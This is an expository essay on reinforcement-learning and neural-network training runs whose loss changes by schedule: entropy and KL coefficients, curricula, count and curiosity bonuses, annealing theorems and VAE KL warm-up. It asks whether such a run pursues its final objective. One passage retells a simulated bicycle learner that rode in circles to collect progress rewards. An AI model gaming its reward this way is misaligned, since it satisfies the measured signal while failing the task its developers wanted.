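# Training runs whose loss changes by design: one objective, a sequence of objectives, or none

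## Training runs that change their own loss

Machine learning shapes a model by repeated small corrections. The model contains a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which researchers write together as $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta)$ turns any setting of those numbers into one score, and a lower score is better. For a model that predicts text, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the words that actually came next. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

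$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. A training run repeats this step hundreds or millions of times, from the initial parameters to the final model.

In the textbook case the loss $L$ stays the same throughout training, and it is clear that the run pursues low values of $L$. In many other runs, developers write a schedule, a rule that changes the loss, the weights of its terms or the training data during training. The update at step $t$ then follows the gradient of $L_t$, and $L_t$ may differ from the loss a thousand steps later. The loss in force at the end is the final objective. Researchers' working habits and their mathematics suggest different answers to whether the run was pursuing that objective all along, something else, or nothing.

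### Policies and rewards

Most of the relevant runs belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of from correct answers. The program's behaviour is its policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out how this applies to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the reward is typically zero until the answer is complete, when a checker or a scoring model grades it. The quantity to maximise is the expected sum of rewards, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

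$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}\Big]$$

Raising $J$ is the same as lowering the loss $-J$. The algorithm estimates the gradient from behaviour sampled from the current policy, then raises the probability of actions that were followed by high returns. It therefore learns nothing about actions the policy never tries. If the policy settles early on mediocre behaviour, the data it then produces contain little else.

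The task reward is the reward for doing the job itself. The methods below add terms to it, change its weight, or change the tasks that supply it.

### What the schedules change

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. For a state $s$ it is

$$H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading probability across its actions. With two actions, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has 0.33. The loss becomes $L_t = -J - \alpha_t H$, where $J$ is the expected reward, $H$ is the entropy and the coefficient $\alpha_t$ is called the temperature. If a policy chooses once between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, the best policy under this loss picks the better action with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\alpha})$. That is 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and more than 99.99%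 at 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore changes which policy is best, not just how fast the policy learns.

Developers usually add the bonus to prevent premature convergence, the early habit just described. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes how this happens in language models. As training raises the rewards, the samples contain fewer below-average answers to counteract the policy's drift towards the answers it already favours. The drift then reinforces itself, and the entropy can collapse within a few steps. A large permanent bonus would make the policy choose at random more often than the task warrants, so developers often start with a high coefficient and reduce it. It is less clear how much language models need an explicit entropy bonus, since Yang and colleagues cite strong results both with and without one.

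A KL penalty holds the policy near a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. It adds to the loss the term

$$\beta_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta_t \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The two devices are close relatives. If the reference policy gives each of $K$ actions the same probability, the divergence equals $\log K - H$, and a KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus plus a constant. With a pretrained model as the reference, the penalty protects the particular spread of answers that the model already had. A falling $\beta_t$ releases the policy from that starting point by degrees.

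Curricula deal with tasks that are too hard to learn from scratch. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, illustrate the idea with Quick Chess, a set of games for children. The first game has only pawns, on a board of five squares by five; the next adds the king; the last is chess. Their formal definition is a graph whose arrows state which training samples come before which, and every path through the graph ends at a single target task. In terms of the loss, one can write a curriculum over tasks $1,\dots,m$ as

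$$L_t(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i(t)\, L_i(\theta), \qquad \sum_i w_i(t) = 1$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$ and the weight moves towards the target task as the run proceeds. Developers can also keep the tasks and change the grading. Yang and colleagues describe a method for code generation that first pays for each unit test that a program passes, and later pays only for a fully correct program.

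Sparse rewards call for a different remedy. If a robot receives a reward only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place, a clumsy beginner may never receive one, and the gradient then carries no information at all. An exploration bonus fills the gap with a payment for novelty. The count-based version depends on $N(s)$, the number of visits to state $s$ so far:

$$b(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

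The bonus is 1 on the first visit to a state, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Halving it takes four times as many visits, so it shrinks quickly at first and then very slowly. The bonuses add up to about 18.6 by the hundredth visit, and the total grows without limit with further visits.

Counting visits directly doesn't work when almost every state is new, as with images or long texts. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes the coin-flipping network, a substitute that Lobel and colleagues devised in 2023. Each time a state turns up, the algorithm draws a new random list of $+1$s and $-1$s and trains a small network to predict that list from the state. Because the lists are random, the network's best output is the average of all the lists drawn for that state. After one visit, the average is the list itself, so each entry has size 1. After $n$ visits, each entry is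 the average of $n$ coin flips, which has a mean square of $1/n$. Taking the square root gives $1/\sqrt{n}$ again, without counting visits.

Curiosity rewards replace the count with a prediction error. A second network $\hat f_\phi$ learns, during the same run, to predict what follows an action, and the policy earns more where the prediction is worse:

$$b(s,a,s') = \big\| \hat f_\phi(s,a) - s' \big\|^2$$

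Here $s'$ is the state that actually followed, usually in a compressed representation. The bonus shrinks in familiar states as $\hat f_\phi$ improves there, except where the environment has noise that no network can learn to predict, such as a television showing static.

### Clocks and histories

A clock-driven schedule is a function of the training step alone. *HiGFRL* (2026), on a system that assigns interdependent computing jobs to machines in a cloud, has a plain example. Its entropy coefficient is

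$$\beta_t = \max\Big(\beta_{\mathrm{end}},\; \beta_{\mathrm{start}} - \frac{t}{T_{\max}}(\beta_{\mathrm{start}} - \beta_{\mathrm{end}})\Big)$$

a straight line down to a floor. (The letter is $\beta$, but the device is the entropy bonus, with the role that $\alpha_t$ had above.) With a starting value of 0.01 and a floor of 0.001, numbers chosen here for illustration, the coefficient at the halfway point is 0.0055 whatever the policy has or has not learned. Steps work as well as slopes: *ReToolSQL* (2026) reports a KL weight that drops at steps 40 and 80 in a run that trains a model to write database queries.

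*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned an online strategy game by playing against itself while its entropy coefficient and learning rate were gradually lowered. Lowering the entropy coefficient changed the loss, because the coefficient weights one of the loss's terms. Lowering the learning rate only made the training steps smaller.

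A history-driven schedule depends on what the learner has done. The count bonus is an example, since the bonus for a given state at step 10,000 depends on where the policy has gone and cannot be known until the run reaches that step. *Count Counts* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It uses a coin-flipping network to reward a model for reasoning that differs from what it has produced before, on the grounds that a fixed, sparse reward for correct answers limits exploration. Two runs of such a method from different random seeds are therefore trained on different sequences of losses.

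Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes nearly the same distinction, between schedule-driven signals, which ignore performance, and experience-driven signals, such as visit counts and prediction errors. He also separates two ways for a reward to vary. A person or an update rule may revise the rule that computes the reward, or that rule may stay fixed while its input changes, as when a fixed formula sets the reward according to the current step of a plan. Bahrpeyma classifies count bonuses as revision because he treats the count as a parameter that experience updates. One could equally treat the count as an input, part of an enlarged description of the situation, in which case the formula $1/\sqrt{N}$ never changes. Both descriptions fit the same algorithm, so whether the objective changes depends on which one is used.

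A temperature can also depend on the run's history. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) proposes lowering the temperature from a high value to almost zero, slowly while the agent's rewards vary a great deal and faster once they settle. The formula for this schedule comes from minimising the cumulative cost of adapting to each temperature change, so the schedule solves a different optimisation problem from the one the policy is solving at any given step.

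### A run with both kinds of schedule

Many schedules mix the two. In *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026) fine-tuned models that build a picture token by token from a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens. Each run lasts 600 iterations. The reward combines three scores: how well the picture matches its label, how much people would probably like it, and how much it helps the generated pictures as a group resemble real ones. The loss subtracts an entropy bonus with coefficient $c_{\mathrm{eff}}$ and includes a KL term that discourages large changes in the model's output distribution.

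The clock supplies a base value for the coefficient, $c_{\mathrm{sched}}$. During the first 5% of the run, 30 iterations, it climbs from 0 to 0.0022. It stays there until iteration 510. Over the last 90 iterations it falls along a cosine curve towards a smaller value, so that the model can concentrate on the reward. A correction from the run's history then multiplies this base value:

$$c_{\mathrm{eff}} = \mathrm{clip}\big(c_{\mathrm{sched}}\; e^{\,3(\hat H_{\mathrm{target}} - \hat H)},\; 0.00007,\; 0.004\big)$$

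$\hat H$ is the policy's measured entropy as a fraction of the largest possible entropy. The target is 10% above the entropy of the pretrained model, and "clip" keeps the result between the two limits. Deviations of up to 0.015 trigger no correction. If the entropy is 0.1 below the target in mid-run, the coefficient rises by 35%, to about 0.0030. If it is 0.2 below, the formula gives slightly more than 0.004, which is clipped to the upper limit.

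The loss also changes in a way that Baran and colleagues do not present as a schedule. To judge whether a picture helps the group, the algorithm compares the statistics of recent output with and without it, using a running average that takes half its weight from the newest batch. The same picture can therefore earn a positive reward at one iteration and a negative one later, when the generator is already producing plenty of similar pictures. Even with the entropy coefficient frozen, the loss would still have changed with the history of the run.

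Baran and colleagues also compared the full method with simpler ones. A coefficient on a schedule alone and a fixed coefficient gave almost the same results, with Inception Scores (a measure that rewards pictures a classifier recognises confidently) of 226.66 and 226.39, and a recall, which measures coverage of the real pictures, of 0.61 each. With the correction, the Inception Score was lower, at 215.90, and recall was slightly higher, at 0.63. These are single figures per method and the gap in recall is small, but in this case the correction, which responds to the run's history, seems to have changed the final result more than the schedule did.

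### Three things that could have an aim

Discussions of "the goal of training" tend to conflate the task, the reward and the behavior learned. An example from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), retold by Bahrpeyma, helps to separate them. The task was to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Because the task reward was hard to obtain, the learner was also rewarded for progress. It learned to ride in circles and collect the progress rewards repeatedly.

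The developers wanted the bicycle to reach its destination. The run followed the gradient of a loss that included rewards for progress, and the trained policy steered in circles. We can learn what developers want from what they write and from how they evaluate the result. In Bahrpeyma's notation, they train on $R+F$, the task reward plus an added term, and evaluate by $R$. We can learn what a policy is disposed to do by testing it in new situations. The run is a process, distinct from both the developers and the policy, and saying that it "pursues" something is shorthand that needs a definition.

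A training run's objective can be defined in at least three ways. Under the local test, the objective at step $t$ is the loss whose gradient the run follows at that step. Under the terminal test, it is the loss whose optimum the run reaches. Under the robustness test, it is whatever result the run still reaches after a disturbance, such as a nudge to the parameters, a different seed or a change to an early part of the schedule. The three definitions agree when the loss is fixed and has one minimum, and the run takes enough steps of a sensible size, so textbooks don't need to distinguish them.

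A run with a single parameter $x$ can separate them. Its loss is $(x-1)^2$ for the first half and $(x^2-1)^2$ for the second. The early loss has its minimum at $x=1$, and the later one has minima at $x=1$ and $x=-1$. An undisturbed run goes to 1 and stays there. The local test gives a different answer for each half. The terminal test does not distinguish the losses, since $x=1$ minimises both. If the parameter is pushed to $-0.5$ early in the first half, the run returns to 1. If it is pushed there in the second half, it slides to $-1$ and stays there. The run therefore recovers a low value of the later loss whenever the disturbance comes, but it recovers the particular solution only if the disturbance comes early. The example also shows what researchers call path dependence, because an undisturbed run with $(x+1)^2$ in the first half would have finished at $-1$ under the same final objective.

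The image-model run gives an equally mixed result. Under the local test, its objective is the reward plus an entropy bonus whose weight is 0.0022 for most of the run, before the correction, and much less at the end. The terminal test depends on whether the policy at iteration 600 lies near the optimum of the final loss, which Baran and colleagues had no reason to measure. They did record that entropy rose during training for one of their models. The two-action example suggests that entropy should be low at the optimum of a loss with hardly any entropy bonus left. The KL term and the reward for resembling the whole range of real pictures might account for the rise, or the run may have stopped far from any optimum, which is at least as plausible after 600 iterations of fine-tuning.

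The robustness test identifies something different, an entropy target 10% above the pretrained model's entropy. This target appears in the rule that sets a coefficient but in no term of the loss. If a disturbance at iteration 300 lowered the entropy to 0.1 below the target, the correction would increase the bonus, which should bring the entropy back up. The same disturbance at iteration 590 would probably go uncorrected, because the correction would multiply a coefficient already close to its floor, with only ten iterations left. These predictions come from the formula, not an experiment, and a real run might recover more or less well. This one short run has a list of losses, an optimum that it may never have approached, and an entropy target that is not in its loss.

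A single answer requires favouring one of these tests or explaining away their disagreement, and four views do so. On the first, the run pursues its final objective and the earlier losses are a means of reaching it, as in theorems about slowly falling temperatures. On the second, it pursues one fixed objective behind the changes, such as a constraint on entropy or a total over the whole history of learning, and the changing loss weights are by-products. On the third, it pursues a sequence of objectives, each while it is in force. On the fourth, it has no objective of its own, and any purpose belongs to the developers or lies in the schedule they wrote.

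## The view that the run pursues its final objective

On this view, a run has one objective throughout, its final loss, and the earlier losses are means of minimizing it. For example, a developer who lowers an entropy bonus to zero during training wants a policy that earns a high task reward. The bonus is there to keep the policy trying alternatives until it finds a good one.

No author seems to have defended the view at length, so it has to be reconstructed, mainly from theorems about annealing (the gradual lowering of a temperature or another coefficient) and from the terms researchers use to state them. Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024), in *Entropy Annealing for Policy Mirror Descent in Continuous Time and Space*, call the change that an entropy bonus makes to the solution a "regularization bias". This bias is measured from the solution without the bonus, and their theorems show how fast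 a run approaches that solution. The view therefore rests on the terminal test, which identifies a run's objective by the optimum the run reaches, so it applies only to runs that reach one.

### Two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0

Take again the single choice between a good action, worth 1, and a bad action, worth 0. If $p$ is the probability of the good action, an entropy bonus with temperature $\alpha$ makes the quantity to maximise

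$$p + \alpha\big[-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

Its slope is zero where

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the good action, which is 0 for an even split and grows as the policy comes to prefer that action. Solving for $p$ gives the formula already stated for this example. A KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ adds only the log-odds of the reference policy:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

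If the reference policy picks the good action 20% of the time, the best probability of the good action is:

| Coefficient | With an entropy bonus | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.9998 |

With a penalty coefficient of 1, the best policy still picks the bad action more often than the good one. At 0.1, the reference has little effect because its log-odds of −1.39 are small compared with the 10 that the reward contributes. Each loss with a positive coefficient has exactly one best policy, and as the coefficient falls, the best policy moves steadily towards always choosing the good action.

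A developer might not begin with the final loss because learning can be slow from a bad starting point. Suppose the policy starts with $p = 0.01$. The gradient of the reward with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, or only 0.0099. An entropy bonus at temperature 1 raises the gradient to 0.055, more than five times as much, because it also pushes the policy away from being lopsided. Once $p$ reaches 0.73, the bonus cancels the reward's gradient, so it has to shrink for the policy to improve further.

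Under a KL penalty, the policy can't learn a good action that the reference policy never picks, because the action's log-odds start at minus infinity and no finite addition can raise them. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an action is any number between 0 and 1 and only one half earns a reward. A reference policy that draws numbers uniformly hits exactly one half with probability zero, so the best policies under the penalty earn nothing, however small the coefficient, while the best possible reward is 1. A language model gives every token some probability, so the problem does not arise in this strict form. But if the reference gives the good action a probability of two in a billion, with the same rewards, the coefficient has to fall below 0.05 before the policy picks it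 more than half the time.

### What the annealing theorems guarantee

Real tasks involve many states and consequences that unfold over time. Sethi and colleagues analyse a state that moves partly at random inside a bounded region while a policy steers it. Costs accumulate until the state leaves the region, and a lower total is better. Training runs continuously, so the theory has a running time $s$ where an ordinary run has a step count. If $v_\alpha$ denotes the cost including an entropy penalty of weight $\alpha$, and a star marks the lowest achievable cost, the policy's error obeys

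$$v_0^{\pi_s} - v_0^* \;\le\; \big(v_{\alpha_s}^{\pi_s} - v_{\alpha_s}^*\big) + \big(v_{\alpha_s}^* - v_0^*\big)$$

The first bracket is the optimisation error, the distance between the current policy and the best one under the current loss. The second is the bias, which the current temperature causes even if the policy is optimal for the current loss. The final-objective view holds only if both vanish.

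With a fixed temperature, the optimisation error vanishes but the bias remains. The bound on the optimisation error is a starting distance multiplied by $\alpha/(e^{\alpha s}-1)$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature and $s$ is the running time. After a running time of 5, this factor is 0.007 at a temperature of 1 and 0.15 at a temperature of 0.1. A high temperature therefore gives fast convergence to a solution with a large bias.

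As the temperature falls, both brackets shrink to zero at a speed that depends on the action space. With finitely many actions, the schedule $\alpha_s = 1/(1+s)$ gives an error of at most a constant divided by $s$. For continuous actions, Sethi and colleagues get an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{s}$, up to a logarithmic factor, with the slower schedule $1/\sqrt{1+s}$. This rate requires an extra assumption about how fast the bias shrinks with the temperature; without it they still prove convergence, but without a rate. Faster cooling can worsen the guarantee for continuous actions. The schedule $\ln(1+s)/(1+s)$ gives a bound of about $1/\ln s$, which is 0.11 at $s=10{,}000$, compared with 0.01 for $1/\sqrt{s}$. These are upper bounds on the error, so a real run might do better.

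The theorems also assume exact gradients, random motion that can push the state in every direction, a reference distribution that covers all the actions, and a policy that can take any form in each state. A neural network trained on samples meets few of these conditions.

Applied to the two-action choice, the same equations have a simple solution. Write $\ell$ for the log-odds of the good action and start from an even split, $\ell=0$. Then

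$$\frac{d\ell}{ds} = 1-\alpha_s\,\ell, \qquad \alpha_s=\frac{1}{1+s} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \ell(s)=\tfrac12\Big[(1+s)-\frac{1}{1+s}\Big]$$

The optimal log-odds for the loss in force at time $s$ are $1/\alpha_s = 1+s$. The run's log-odds therefore stay at about half the optimal value throughout. At $s=9$ the run gives the good action probability 0.993, while the optimum of the current loss is 0.99995. The run never reaches the optimum of any loss along the way, but it approaches the optimum of the last one. This favours the final-objective view over the view that the run reaches one goal after another.

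The same calculation doesn't support the idea that the early losses help. With no entropy bonus, the log-odds would be 9 at $s=9$, and the policy would pick the good action with probability 0.9999. The bonus only slowed this run down, because the update uses the exact reward of both actions, so exploration can't reveal anything new.

The general theorems are a reason for similar caution. If developers know in advance that the run will last for time $S$, a constant temperature of $1/S$ also gives an error of order $1/S$ with finitely many actions. For continuous actions, the best constant temperature has a better guarantee than the annealed schedule. The advantage of annealing is that developers don't need to fix the length of the run beforehand. The proof for continuous actions does seem to need some entropy. The best policy then usually puts all its probability on a single action, so its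 KL divergence from any spread-out starting policy is infinite, which makes the standard bound without entropy infinite too.

### How slowly the temperature must fall

Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, used a falling temperature before reinforcement learning did. It searches for the lowest point of a function $f$ that has many local minima. At each step it proposes a random move to a neighbouring point. It always accepts a downhill move, and it accepts an uphill move of height $h$ with probability $e^{-h/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. If $T$ stays fixed for long enough, and each move is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the search visits each point with probability proportional to $e^{-f/T}$. This distribution minimises the average of $f$ minus $T$ times the entropy, so the search in effect minimises the entropy-regularised loss of the previous examples. Lowering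 $T$ concentrates the search on the lowest points.

Hajek worked out how slowly $T$ must fall in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988). Let $d$ be the height that the search must climb to escape from the deepest local minimum that is not a global one. Under mild conditions on the possible moves, the probability of ending at a global minimum tends to 1 exactly when

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} e^{-d/T_k} = \infty$$

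Each term is roughly the chance of escaping the trap at step $k$. If the sum is infinite, the search eventually escapes; if it is finite, the search can stay trapped forever. For the schedule $T_k = c/\ln(1+k)$, the sum is infinite when $c \ge d$ and finite when $c$ is smaller. This schedule cools very slowly. With $c=d=1$, the temperature reaches 0.1 after about 22,000 steps and 0.05 after about 485 million. Multiplying the temperature by 0.99 at each step is far more practical, but it makes the sum finite.

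Hajek's theorem strongly supports the final-objective view wherever the theorem applies, since a sufficiently slow cooling schedule finds the lowest value of $f$ from any starting point. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a search that is cooled quickly. Simulated annealing also differs from training a policy with an entropy bonus, because its randomness moves the candidate solution itself and can carry it over a barrier. The entropy bonus makes the policy's actions more random, but the policy's parameters still follow a gradient.

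Slow cooling is unnecessary when the algorithm can compute the value of every action exactly. Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019), in *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes*, study dynamic programming, in which a program repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from a full description of the environment. If $\lambda_t$ bounds the size of the entropy term at iteration $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the error after $N$ iterations is at most a constant times

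$$\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,N-t}\lambda_t$$

plus a term that shrinks like $\gamma^N$. The factor $\gamma^{N-t}$ measures how much an early loss still matters at the end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the temperature used 50 iterations before the end counts for only half a percent of its size. It follows that slow cooling makes the error shrink only as fast as the temperature, and cooling faster than $\gamma^t$ costs nothing, because the method then converges at the same rate as it would without entropy.

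This is close to a proof that early losses don't affect the final result, but it depends on the program having access to every state and action, whatever the policy does. Smirnova and Dohmatob point out that cooling too fast leads to insufficient exploration, a problem that exact dynamic programming doesn't have. They also mention an earlier proof that SARSA, an algorithm that learns the values of actions from experience, converges with a decaying temperature.

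Policy gradient in tabular problems, where the policy has a separate parameter for every state-action pair, lies between these cases. In *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024) reduce the entropy bonus in stages and prove that the run converges to the best policy. The run needs about $1/\epsilon$ iterations to come within $\epsilon$ of the best value when the gradients are exact, and about $1/\epsilon^3$ when they are estimated from samples, under additional assumptions and ignoring logarithms. Earlier work had already proved the $1/\epsilon$ rate for exact gradients with no entropy bonus, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they prove no advantage for the bonus. In their experiments, the bonus made the algorithms more robust to bad starting points, as the calculation with $p=0.01$ would suggest.

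Two features make these tabular problems well behaved. Every point where the gradient vanishes is a global optimum, so there are no traps of the kind that worried Hajek. Lu and colleagues also assume that episodes start in every state with equal probability, which removes the need to explore. Developers add entropy bonuses when training large models because they expect poor exploration and premature convergence, problems that the assumptions in the proofs largely rule out.

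### A penalty on each step

A KL penalty may refer to a fixed policy or to the policy as it stood one update ago. The formulas look almost alike, but the two penalties do different things, and both appear in the algorithm that Sethi and colleagues analyse. In the two-action example, let $\beta$ be the weight on divergence from a fixed reference with log-odds $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\kappa$ the weight on divergence from the previous policy. The update is then

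$$\ell_{n+1} = \ell_n + \frac{1}{\kappa}\big[1-\beta(\ell_n-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

The policy stops moving when the bracket is zero, at $\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}+1/\beta$. The weight $\kappa$ does not change that point and only sets the size of each step.

If $\beta=0$ and $\kappa=1$, a policy that starts by picking the good action 20% of the time reaches 40% after one update, 65% after two, 83% after three and 99.98% after ten. A penalty of the same strength towards the fixed starting policy would keep it at 40% indefinitely. A schedule for $\kappa$ therefore resembles a schedule for the learning rate. Someone who applies the local test literally may say that it changes the loss, because the penalty is part of what each update minimises, but the policy still converges to the same optimum. A schedule for $\beta$ changes that optimum, and the policy can reach the unpenalised one only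 if $\beta$ goes to zero.

This separation weakens when the policy gathers its own data. TRPO and PPO, two widely used algorithms, keep successive policies close together so that they can reuse each batch of experience. Ma (2022) argues in *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning* that this restriction suppresses exploration. If that is right, the size of the steps can determine which actions the policy ever tries, and therefore which policy the run ends with.

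### Coefficients that stop above zero

The theorems describe the limit as the coefficient goes to zero, but many schedules stop before reaching zero. The HiGFRL scheduler lowers its entropy coefficient linearly to a floor. Baran and colleagues keep theirs above 0.00007 throughout the image-model run and correct it using a rule that responds to measured entropy.

In that case "final objective" can mean two things. If it means the loss in force at the last step, the run optimizes for a policy that earns reward and remains slightly random, and the theorem about fixed temperatures is the relevant one. If it means the task reward alone, the run stops short of its objective by design. A temperature floor that is harmless when actions differ greatly in reward can permanently keep the policy from reliably choosing the better action when they differ little. With a temperature of 0.001, the best policy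 chooses an action that is better by 0.01 more than 99.99% of the time, but chooses one that is better by only 0.001 73% of the time.

Ma gives a general bound. His version of the bonus changes the best achievable value by at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha\, C_H$$

where $C_H$ is the largest possible entropy. For two actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a temperature of 0.01, that is 0.69, against a possible total of 100 if every step can earn a reward of 1. He observes that his entropy term is not potential-based shaping, a kind of added reward that never changes which policy is best, and concludes that developers should anneal it.

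His own tests only partly support that advice. On two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, runs with a decaying temperature did better than runs without decay, and large starting temperatures hurt performance. But small constant temperatures also performed well. These tests come from one author and cover only two environments, but they fit the arithmetic. A small enough bonus barely changes the final objective, so removing it makes little difference.

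### Curricula as continuation

The final-objective view fits a curriculum most naturally, because the last task in a curriculum is by definition the one the developers care about. The mathematical version of the idea comes from continuation methods, which approach a hard optimisation problem by starting from a smooth objective that is easy to optimise and gradually changing it into the difficult one. Easy examples should give a smoother loss than the full data, so training on them first would be the start of such a change. Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Learning*, credit Bengio and colleagues (2009) with linking curricula to continuation methods.

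Pathak and Paffenroth (2025), in *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods*, write the blend as

$$\tilde L(\theta,\lambda) = \lambda L(\theta) + (1-\lambda)M(\theta)$$

where $M$ is the easy loss, $L$ is the hard one, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. The run first finds a minimum of $M$. Each small increase in $\lambda$ then moves the minimum slightly, and a few gradient steps from the old minimum should find the new one. If this works all the way to $\lambda=1$, the run arrives at a minimum of $L$ without ever having had to search for it from a random starting point.

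The implicit function theorem guarantees that the minimum moves smoothly as long as the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Where the loss becomes flat in some direction, the path can fold back or split into branches. At a fold, the minimum that the run has been following disappears, and the run moves downhill from there. The method doesn't guarantee that the run will reach a good minimum of $L$, or that the path contains one.

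Pathak and Paffenroth avoid this problem by measuring progress by the distance travelled along the path instead of by $\lambda$. Their algorithm can then follow the path round a fold, where $\lambda$ falls for a while before it rises again. They tested it on small networks, using images of handwritten digits shrunk to six by six pixels. A one-layer classifier reached a test accuracy of 78% with ordinary training and 83% with their method, though a variant that changed the brightness of the images reached only 77%. These experiments are too small to show much about whether continuation scales.

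One would like to know when a curriculum leaves the final optimum where it was, and Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, have an answer. They replace the average loss by an average utility, $U(\theta)$, the mean over all the examples of $e^{-L_i(\theta)}$, where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. A curriculum gives example $i$ a sampling probability $p_i$, and the utility becomes

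$$U_p(\theta) = U(\theta) + \mathrm{Cov}[U_\theta, p]$$

The covariance term is large when the curriculum favours the examples that the model with parameters $\theta$ fits well. If the same parameters maximise both $U$ and the covariance, they also maximise $U_p$. The curriculum then leaves the best solution unchanged and widens the gap in objective value between it and other solutions, so the objective may rise more steeply towards it.

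The condition is hard to meet. Hacohen and Weinshall's "ideal curriculum" weights each example by how well the best model fits it, and even with these weights, their result holds only if the utility varies across examples by about the same amount for all plausible parameters. Nobody has the best model before training, so they rank images by the confidence of another trained network, or of the same network after a first training run.

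Whether a curriculum moves the optimum also depends on the choice of utility. Suppose the task is to fit one number $\theta$ to the data 1, 1, 1 and 5 with the loss $L=(\theta-x)^2$, and the curriculum begins with the three easy examples, the 1s. The best value for these is 1. The average loss over all four examples is lowest at 2, so the optimum moves when the 5 is added. If the utility $e^{-L}$ is averaged instead, the optimum stays almost exactly at 1, because an example that the model misses badly adds almost nothing to the average. In this example the move to 2 is harmless, since the final loss has a single minimum and gradient descent reaches it from anywhere.

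Hacohen and Weinshall's own measurements raise a doubt about this view for neural networks, which have many minima. They trained a network in the ordinary way on 2,500 images of small mammals. They then ranked the images by difficulty with the help of three other networks, one ranking per network, and computed the trained network's gradient on the 250 easiest images in each ranking. The three gradients were similar to one another but far from the gradient on the full data, while 250 random images gave nearly the same gradient as the full data. They took this as a sign that the curriculum steers the weights towards different local minima from those of ordinary training.

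The curriculum produced higher test accuracy over 50 repetitions, and a random ordering did no better than ordinary training. A simplified version, which began with the easiest images and then switched once to the whole set, did about as well as a gradual one. The early loss therefore seems to be an effective means to the final objective. But if it leads to a different minimum of the same final loss, the final loss alone doesn't determine which solution the run reaches.

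### KL warm-up in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns a data item $x$, such as a picture or a sentence, into a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over compact codes $z$, and the decoder $p(x\mid z)$ tries to reconstruct the item from a code. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \beta_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

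where $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution over codes, usually a bell curve. With $\beta_t=1$, the expression is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the data, so raising it is a principled way to fit the model. With $\beta_t$ below 1, it can exceed that log-probability and is no longer a bound.

Holding the weight at 1 from the first step often fails. Early in training, the decoder is poor at using the code, so putting information in the code raises the KL term by more than it lowers the reconstruction loss. The encoder then learns to output $p(z)$ whatever the input, and the decoder learns to ignore the code, a failure called posterior collapse. Bowman and colleagues encountered it when training such models on sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2016), and they raised the weight gradually from 0 to 1. Sønderby and colleagues used a similar warm-up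 in *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (2016).

In KL warm-up, the coefficient on the penalty rises during training, and the penalty is part of the objective the developers want. Early in the run, the loss is nearly that of a plain autoencoder, which measures only reconstruction error. By the end, it is exactly the intended bound, with no unwanted term left over, so warm-up fits the final-objective view more clearly than most entropy schedules do.

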